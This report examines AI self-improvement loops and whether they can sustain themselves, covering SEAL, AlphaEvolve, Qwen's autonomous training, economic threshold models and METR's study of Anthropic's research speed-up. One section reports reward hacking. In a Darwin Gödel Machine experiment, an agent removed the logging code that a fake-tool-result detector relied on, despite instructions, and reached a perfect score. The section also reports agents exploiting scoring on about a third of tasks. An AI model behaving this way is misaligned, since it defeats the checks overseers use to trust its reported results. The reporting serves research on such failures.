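Models already help produce training data for other models by writing examples, choosing among existing ones and grading answers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, trained on a language model's ratings of web pages, that cut a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) to 280 billion. Models that learned from the smaller collection did noticeably better on general knowledge tests. Such a filter improves the next model, so its benefit arrives only after another training run.

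SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, has a much shorter cycle. The model reads a passage and writes its own study notes, such as a list of things that follow from the text. A brief round of fine-tuning on the notes changes the model's weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. The notes that lead to the best answers become training examples for writing notes, so the model also gets better at teaching itself.

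In SEAL, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote notes on a passage and trained on them. Testing each set of notes took less than a minute. Before training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself barely changed this, but training on its own notes raised it to 47%, about as high as with notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. As the model absorbed many passages in a row, it began to forget the earlier ones. SEAL therefore shows that a system can quickly change its weights to store particular facts, which is much less than becoming more capable in general.

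Another loop, A-Evolve-Training, tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model and used the results to plan its next experiments. It slightly raised the model's test scores over four cycles, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubted that such experiments lead convincingly towards full recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades, and that independently doing research and developing new training methods and hardware is far harder.

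### Speeding up the training of large models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to improve other programs. The models propose changes to the code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Chen and colleagues count it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development.

One of the programs was a matrix multiplication routine that Google uses when it trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work into smaller pieces, which made the routine 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google said this kind of work took days of automated experiments, while expert engineers needed weeks.

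A 1% saving on a three-month run is about one day. The two percentages imply that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Gemini helped to shorten its successors' training, which is a real feedback loop, but each pass included a full training run and saved very little time.

Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has reported similar work. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* describes how Qwen3.7-Max improved a routine for an Alibaba chip that was not in its training data. The model ran 432 tests, about one every five minutes, and made the routine ten times as fast as the reference version. This is impressive engineering, but it makes a model cheaper to run without making it more capable.

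Alibaba made its strongest claim at its cloud conference in September 2026, where it said that Qwen3.8-Max had worked on its own training for more than a month with no human participation, according to IT之家's Chinese report from the event, *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026). The model built the training process, produced data, designed experiments and looked for defects, and it completed 33 useful rounds, about one a day. A new version of the model scored 45 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 40.

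Alibaba credited the gain to the loop together with other training techniques, so the 33 rounds could account for any share of it. If the whole gain came from the loop, it would be the most important result so far, because it would show a large model improving its own weights every day.

In an earlier demonstration, Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a research paper on choosing training data and no starting code. *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in about five days the model ran 33 training jobs, reproduced the paper's six main results and tested 18 ideas of its own. Its best method beat the paper's by 2.7 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the set has only 30 problems, so the margin is less than one problem per attempt. The model's ability to run research experiments independently for five days is more striking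 than its score. Naam calls Alibaba's claims strong and accepts that powerful models can now train and improve smaller ones, but he sees no clear evidence yet of more autonomous self-improvement.

### The need for a checkable score

All these loops use something other than the model's own opinion to decide whether a change is an improvement. Chen and colleagues rank the signals for judging changes by reliability, from programs that check formal proofs down to a model's judgement of its own work. They find that the strongest evidence of self-improvement comes from tasks with the most reliable signals, which is why most experiments concern code and mathematics. They also cite research showing that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make their answers worse when they try. In a study of literary translation, repeated revision improved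 fluency much more than accuracy.

The score also has to be cheap, because a loop uses it in every cycle. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot. At $350 a test, most of the $22,000 bill probably went on testing. Darzi and colleagues tried to reduce testing by predicting which rewrites would help. Each run first used thousands of test attempts to learn to predict, and the predictions still matched the measured results only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34 (1 is perfect). Their method did slightly better than the alternatives on the same budget, but it could not replace the tests.

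A system may also raise its score without doing the task any better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in which the model claimed to have run a tool but had only written out an invented result. Their detector relied on special markers that the scaffold added to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the detector counted the result as fake. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, one agent removed the code that wrote them, so the detector could no longer catch invented results. The agent reached a perfect score this way after only two modifications.

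The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They noticed the cheating because the program was small and they could read its short history of changes. In a longer run, later agents would inherit such a change and build on it, and people would have far more code to read.

Srikanth and colleagues used two sets of scores. The research agent saw one while it worked, and the other, which was hidden, determined which rewrites were kept, so a trick that raised only the visible score would not help. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents exploited the scoring fell from 55% to 32% during the run, although nobody had selected for this. The rate for the company's own agent was 39%. A hidden score evidently helps, but the best agent still cheated on about a third of those tasks.

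Much of AI research has no score of this kind. A loop can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues add that somebody must first decide what is worth measuring, and a better test doesn't settle that. In the experiments so far, people made that decision, choosing the benchmarks and writing the rules for accepting a change.

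### Which loops are fast, and what would show broad gains

| What the system changes | Shortest cycle so far | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A routine that runs on chips | about 5 minutes | The routine's share of all computing |
| A small model's weights, to store facts | under a minute | Forgetting, and the narrowness of what it learns |
| The scaffold | under 2 hours | The ability of the model inside |
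| A large model's weights, through further training | about a day, by Alibaba's account | Unknown |
| A new large model | three months or more | Chips, and the length of the training run |

Cycles of hours are therefore possible in several layers, but the gains there have been narrow or have hit a limit that only new weights can raise. A takeover within weeks would require short rounds of further training (the fourth row) to keep making a large model more capable across many fields. A burst lasting months would leave time for some full training runs.

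A convincing demonstration of self-improvement would have to run for dozens of cycles on a fixed amount of computing power without the gains shrinking. The system would have to improve in fields that its training and tests had not covered, and its later versions would have to be better than the first at improving systems. Researchers could check this last condition by giving the first version and a later one the same starting model and budget, and repeating the comparison often enough to rule out luck. AIDE² has met part of this standard for scaffolds, since it used a fixed budget and made gains on unfamiliar tasks, but its comparison between the improved agent and the human-built one was inconclusive.

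For weights, the most useful evidence would come from comparing two copies of the same large model that differ only in whether the loop had run. Alibaba could train a version of Qwen3.8-Max with its other new techniques but without the 33 autonomous rounds, then test both versions on tasks the loop had never used. If the loop alone accounted for most of the five points, and a second month added at least as much as the first, the case for a takeoff within months would be much stronger.

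## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The months view and the years view differ most clearly on whether each round of improvement would make the next one faster, which short experiments cannot show. If better software alone cannot keep progress accelerating at a company that has automated its research, further progress depends on more chips, money and staff, which take years to build up. Whether software is enough depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much researchers can achieve without more computing power for their experiments.

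### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate the returns to software research, *r*, before anyone has automated the work. They divide the rate at which software improved over some past period by the rate at which the research effort behind it grew. Eth and Davidson do this roughly for algorithms in general in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Efficiency on large problems rose by about 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so *r* was around 4. They advise treating that figure with particular caution.

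Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI made more careful estimates in 2024, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each field. Eth and Davidson report the central values of these estimates.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
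| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Four of the five values are above 1, the level at which the loop speeds up. But the plausible range for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant field, is 0.8 to 2.4. The list doesn't include language models, although Eth and Davidson mention preliminary work at Epoch AI that suggested a value at least as high for them.

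Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures. Counting better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model, as well as better training methods, might double *r*. Counting the new abilities that software progress gives AI, which efficiency measures don't capture, might double it again. They therefore guess that *r* is between 1 and 4 if the chip supply grows as it has in the past, and lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply is fixed. Each adjustment is a judgement, and each is large enough to turn a loop that dies away into one that speeds up.

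The reduction for fixed chips matters most. The computing power available to AI researchers grew along with their number, so an estimate that counts only people includes progress that came from the extra chips. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time a new scale of computing became available, and a company with a fixed supply of chips would run out of those.

### The elasticity condition

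In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use elasticities to state the condition for the feedback loop to sustain itself, in a form that also covers today's partly automated research. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5.

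Better software affects the pace of further discovery in two ways. It changes how hard the next discovery is to make, and it produces more capable AI, which does more of the research. The strength of a chain of effects is the product of its links, so the loop sustains itself if

direct effect of software on discovery + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of software on AI capability) > 1

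The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage. If software is 10% better than before, the monthly improvement must be more than 10% larger for the growth rate to rise. Suppose 1% better software directly adds 0.4% to the flow of discoveries and also makes AI 1% more capable, which adds another 0.7%. The total is 1.1, so growth accelerates.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, in summarizing the case against an explosion, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too. This alone does not refute the months view, whose models already assume that ideas get harder to find. That view depends on whether more capable AI makes up the difference.

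To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three factors:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software on AI capability > 1

The first factor is *r*, with staff and chips counted together as research effort. If AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles the effective research effort, the other two factors multiply to 1, so only *r* matters, as in Eth and Davidson's formula.

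Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor at 1, based on estimates that software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. A model trained with twice the computing power has typically scored about 4.5 points higher. This gives a third factor of about 6.5, assuming better software helps as much as more computing power.

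The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if Anthropic's research productivity had risen by more than that when its staff switched from 4.7 to 4.8.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies then had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude sped them up about fourfold. If there was no speed-up in early 2025, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The three factors then multiply to about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

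Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they see signs that each new point raises productivity by more than earlier points did. If the first eight points together had made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the last eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by about 14%, just short of the threshold.

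The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. One recent figure puts software progress from all sources at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. Another adjustment would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use took a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold over a year, research effort would be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, so returns would be lower and the threshold would rise to about 20%. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

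The paper also suggests a way to check the middle factor without relying on people's own reports of their productivity. A company can get more AI research by running more copies of a model or by running a better one. Older estimates imply that one extra point on the index has roughly the same effect as running 15–30% more copies. If half of all research spending went on running those copies, a point would add about 7–15% to research effort, so the loop would reach the threshold only at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would barely be enough. AI companies have published almost nothing about what share of their research spending goes on this now.

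### Naam's weaker loop

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, though he calls the calibration tentative in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He bases the estimate on diminishing returns at each step, which he argues would remain even if AI did all the research and coding. At OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold, or about 7% more experiments per doubling of tokens. Naam also cites steeply diminishing gains from training runs and longer thinking time, and notes that Anthropic has reported needing more powerful AI just to keep up its existing pace of progress.

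Naam's range is closer to the economists' result than it looks. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2% to 4% a point. At that rate, the economists' formula makes the loop four to seven times too weak to sustain itself. Much of the disagreement could be about how much AI speeds up researchers today.

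The comparison between tokens and experiments is harder to interpret. Experiments need chips, so a company short of chips could not run many more of them, however good its agents were. Better agents might also choose more informative experiments without running more of them. The figure is therefore stronger evidence of a chip shortage than of weak agents.

Naam's estimate describes today's feedback loop, whereas Eth and Davidson's argument concerns a company where AI does all the research. Naam also disputes their picture of that company. Their example assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains from adding agents to a hard problem shrink quickly and sometimes stop. Even if output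 grew as the tenth root of the number of agents, doubling output would take 1,024 times as many agents, and most of the larger experiments look worse than that.

Most of that evidence concerns teams working on a single hard problem, whereas AI research includes thousands of separate questions. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, but nobody has shown how much 1,000 would have achieved. His evidence does little to weaken the months view if AI progress consists mainly of many small improvements, but it weakens that view much more if progress depends on a few deep ideas.

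A company could settle much of this with a controlled trial that randomly assigns research teams its newest model or the previous one for some weeks, then compares how much each group improves the software. Gains of 15% or more per point, repeated over several generations of models, would suggest a loop that sustains itself, while gains of about 2% would support Naam's view. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024 and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the threshold is nearer to 7% or 20%.

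### Delay can hide a self-sustaining loop

A loop can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists describe an infection by how many people each patient infects. It compares what comes back from an improvement with how much harder further progress has become:

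reproduction number = (potential gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement in AI could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing, training and release, while progress has become 1.25% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or 1.2. An extra gain of 1% leads to 1.2% after one cycle, 1.44% after two and about 2% after four. If each improvement takes six months to affect research, four cycles would take two years, and a 2% difference would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in test scores.

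Hiring more staff or buying more chips can speed this up only so far. However much research a company does, an extra gain cannot double faster than this:

shortest doubling time = length of the delay × ln 2 ÷ ln (reproduction number)

| Reproduction number | Delay of one week | Delay of one month | Delay of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 weeks | 7 months | 3½ years |
| 1.2 | 4 weeks | 4 months | 2 years |
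| 2 | 1 week | 1 month | 6 months |

A self-sustaining loop would become noticeable quickly if it runs through scaffold edits, but it could go unnoticed for a year or more if it depends on full training runs. If developers found a way to shorten the delay between rounds of improvement, the same loop would become much faster even with an unchanged reproduction number. A safety rule that applies only once progress has visibly accelerated could take effect long after the loop has crossed the threshold for sustaining itself.

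Fast growth does not prove that a loop sustains itself. In Burtsev's model, more money, chips and staff make AI improve faster without changing the reproduction number. Critics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* make a similar point about the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, arguing that the company's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson suggests that the doubling may instead be a single jump, or may result from tests becoming too easy, companies training for the tests, or a shift in computing power towards reinforcement learning.

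Measuring each company separately can also miss a self-sustaining loop. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. Each also learns from the other by reading its papers, hiring its staff or using its models, which adds 0.4. Their combined reproduction number is then 1.1, so progress accelerates across the industry, although neither company's progress would accelerate alone. If both kept their improvements secret, the number would fall back below 1.

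A loop above the threshold may not stay there, because further improvements get harder as software nears its limits. The reproduction number eventually falls below 1 unless new ideas move those limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way for a spurt to end. If training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even perfecting that process would just halve the total computing power needed. The spurt might also be narrow, improving the skills that go into writing better training code much more than AI's ability to do other work. A company's algorithms could then improve explosively without giving it a system much better at persuading people or running a factory.

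Delay also removes the infinite growth that some formulas predict when *r* is above 1. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that those formulas treat feedback as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps. If each step takes a minimum time, only a finite number can fit into a year, so ability stays finite however fast the steps grow in size.

A minimum cycle time can rule out a takeoff within days, but a takeoff within about a year remains possible if each cycle keeps adding more than the last. Suppose each cycle takes three months and adds the square of the system's current level. Starting from 1, its level reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after the fifth cycle, 15 months from the start. If the same rule applied continuously, the level would reach infinity after three months.

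Burtsev proposes checking whether the loop has passed the threshold by measuring four things over several cycles: how much each new model raised research productivity, how much of that gain reached the next model, how long this took, and how much harder further progress had become. An AI company could record all four, but outsiders who see only test scores could not reliably estimate any of them.

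### Researchers and experiments

The analysis so far treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both people to think and chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and about 90% for experiments. An automated staff would do vastly more thinking without adding any chips, and it would leave fewer chips for experiments because some would be needed to run the AI researchers.

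How much this slows progress depends on substitution, the extent to which more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often describe it with this formula:

speed of research = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *L* is research labour and *E* is the number of experiments, both starting at 1, and the halves mean that the two matter equally at the start. *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one can substitute for the other. At 1, labour can replace experiments completely. At 0, each doubling of labour speeds up research by the same percentage. Below 0, labour helps less and less as experiments become scarce. If *ρ* is negative, the first term shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, so research can go at most 2^(−1/*ρ*) times as fast as before.

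| *ρ* | Twice the labour | 10 times | 900 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 times as fast | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden asked five AI researchers about the case in the column for 900 times the labour. The typical answer implied software progress about ten times as fast, which corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.2. The lowest answer implied a *ρ* of roughly −0.5, and the highest implied a *ρ* above 0. Forethought's simulation keeps the effect of each doubling of labour fixed, as if *ρ* were 0, so it has no ceiling of this kind.

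A negative *ρ* limits the speed of research and also weakens the loop as the AI staff grows, because each additional researcher adds less. Suppose *r* is 4 when staff and experiments grow together. With a *ρ* of −0.2, the loop sustains itself until the staff has grown about 240-fold. With a *ρ* of −0.4 it lasts until the staff has grown about 16-fold, and with a *ρ* of −1 only until the staff has tripled. If *r* is 2 or less, progress slows from the start in all three cases.

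Equal shares may also overstate labour's weight. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a one-third weight in the formula, unlimited labour speeds up research at most 1.5 times with a *ρ* of −1, 2.8 times with −0.4 and 7.6 times with −0.2.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers by looking at AI companies' spending. Chips have become cheaper relative to researchers, and how far companies shift their spending in response shows how easily one replaces the other. The data fit opposite conclusions, depending on how large experiments need to be. If an experiment can stay the same size while models grow, labour and computing power look easy to substitute for each other. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two look like strong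 complements, and a shortage of chips would stop the feedback loop. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the September 2026 paper, which describes the earlier findings as inconclusive.

### Whether experiments can get cheaper

The main reply to the computing bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the formula above, *E* would grow along with *L*. If both doubled whenever software became twice as efficient, research would double in speed whatever the value of *ρ*, and the ceilings in the table would no longer apply.

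This reply depends on small experiments being informative about large models. Eth and Davidson's best example is that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This shows that researchers can forecast how a known design will behave at a larger scale. It is weaker evidence that they could use small experiments to discover which new designs will work at a large scale.

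According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest computing scale, compared with 1.5-fold at a small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better algorithm would help only if a company had enough computing power to use it, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could keep inventing better algorithms and gain nothing from them. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. An automated staff with a fixed supply would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that help at its current scale.

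Eth and Davidson also expect a very large staff to waste fewer experiments. It could check each design for errors in advance, stop a run as soon as the result was clear and compare each finding with all earlier ones. The gain could be large, but some of it would come only once. If half of all experiments currently fail because of avoidable mistakes, for example, preventing every mistake would only double the number of useful experiments. The staff could also turn to work that needs little computing power, such as better scaffolds and prompts, but in existing self-modifying agents the underlying model has limited such gains.

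A company in this position would still try to buy more chips. The world's total computing power for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can accelerate progress even when software alone would not. They expect it to be slower, though, because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres. If experiments cannot be made to use much less computing power, AI progress after automation would still depend on the growth of computing power, as people who hold the years view expect.

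Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the bottleneck. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Using AI agents instead of additional people would cost less. The cheapest method would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

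But doubling the staff would reveal little about *ρ*. In the table, twice the labour makes research between 1.33 and 1.41 times as fast, and no survey of managers could detect so small a difference. The cases differ clearly only when labour grows at least tenfold, which is practical with agents and almost impossible with people. A company could give some teams ten times as many agents as others, with the same chips for experiments, and compare their progress on both small and large models. If the larger teams progressed more than three times as fast at both scales, computing power would limit research only weakly. If they progressed less than twice as fast, an automated staff would soon be waiting for experiments to run.

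## How much AI has sped up AI research inside companies

AI companies already run part of the feedback loop under human direction, so outsiders can try to estimate how much faster it has made them. The most detailed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The study, which is the source of the twofold speed-up that changed many forecasts, compared the company's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

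### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code employees produced and the cost of running AI agents.

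All the data came from Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

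Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He promised the company would publish its own analysis. His reason is plausible, but readers can check little beyond one set of test scores, and those scores alone do not show what caused the acceleration.

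### How test scores become a rate of progress

METR worked with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each model a single score based on its test results.
2. Date each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so that unreleased models fit on the same timeline as public ones.
3. Fit one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The slope of each trend is the number of points gained per year.
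4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

The recent trend for Anthropic's models was estimated to be 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. The models gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

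If Anthropic's version uses a scale similar to Epoch's, on which 4.5 points correspond to a doubling of computing power, a slope of 15 points a year is like increasing computing power tenfold every year, and a slope of 29 points a year is like increasing it nearly 90-fold.

The three newest models in the data, all unreleased, affected the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog thezvi that people who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos had been a single leap and that the underlying pace had not changed.

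When METR analysed the scores in other ways, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Its overall range of 1.3 to 3 also reflects disagreement within the team over which interpretations of the redacted evidence were plausible.

Anthropic's safety policy also attaches consequences to a twofold speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

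In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

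### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI would then be speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which fits the effect Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast.

Anthropic's spending on computing power has also grown, which could explain the steeper line instead. METR was confident that computing power for training was not the cause. It was already growing before October 2025, and growth at the same rate cannot make the line steeper. Ball's criticism raised the remaining possibility, the chips that run AI agents. These chips are part of how AI speeds up research, so their effect belongs in AI's share, but it may be hard to keep increasing their number. In dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures, the tenth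 of its researchers who used AI the most were each using at least $7,500 of it a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost were a tenth of that, dprkay thought there was room for only a few more doublings.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work by assisting them, and one described people using Claude to try ten ideas at once and see which worked. But two of the 11 researchers quoted in the study mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another comment favoured a cause other than AI, which Anthropic removed from the text.

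The timing fits AI as a cause, but only loosely. The trend steepens in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. However, better tools should take some time to produce better models, because researchers have to learn to use them and training takes months. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in starting the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI now sustains most of it. The published scores cannot confirm this, because the slope could stay the same even if the cause changed.

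METR also found no convincing evidence of anything likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, ideas, or computing power for training and experiments. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Other explanations for the scores

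The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the scores could reflect a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. If models gain a steady 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 7 that year, the total gain is 22 points. Progress then appears to be about 1.5 times as fast, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. After allowing for such a jump, Ord found that progress was about 1.4 times as fast. dprkay's versions of the graph, with a jump and a steeper line after it, gave 1.6 to 1.7.

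According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the twofold figure more seriously. This is a fair answer to Ord, but readers who accept it must trust evidence they cannot see over the published scores.

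Another objection is that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because it was catching up with OpenAI. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that such models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A LessWrong user pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so reasoning models could explain Anthropic's acceleration too.

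METR's own comparison gives this some support. The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were unusually low or because its models are less closely fitted to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the comparison on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but said he ended up convinced.

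Rodriguez argues that a breakthrough or a hiring spree might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so persistence alone does not identify the cause. It would be more useful to compare the speed of particular parts of model training with how much AI each part uses. METR saw some data of this kind, but the public has not.

The tests may also be unrepresentative. METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer or another language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Naam raised the same concern about benchmarks in general, but his data do not test METR's finding directly, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. The error could also run the other way, since METR saw signs that Anthropic's index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. Rodriguez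 gives the example of mathematics, where growth in test scores has not sped up much even though AI is now solving famous open problems.

### The work that agents finish alone

Completion rates on research tasks measure AI's contribution to research more directly than the test scores of the resulting models do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

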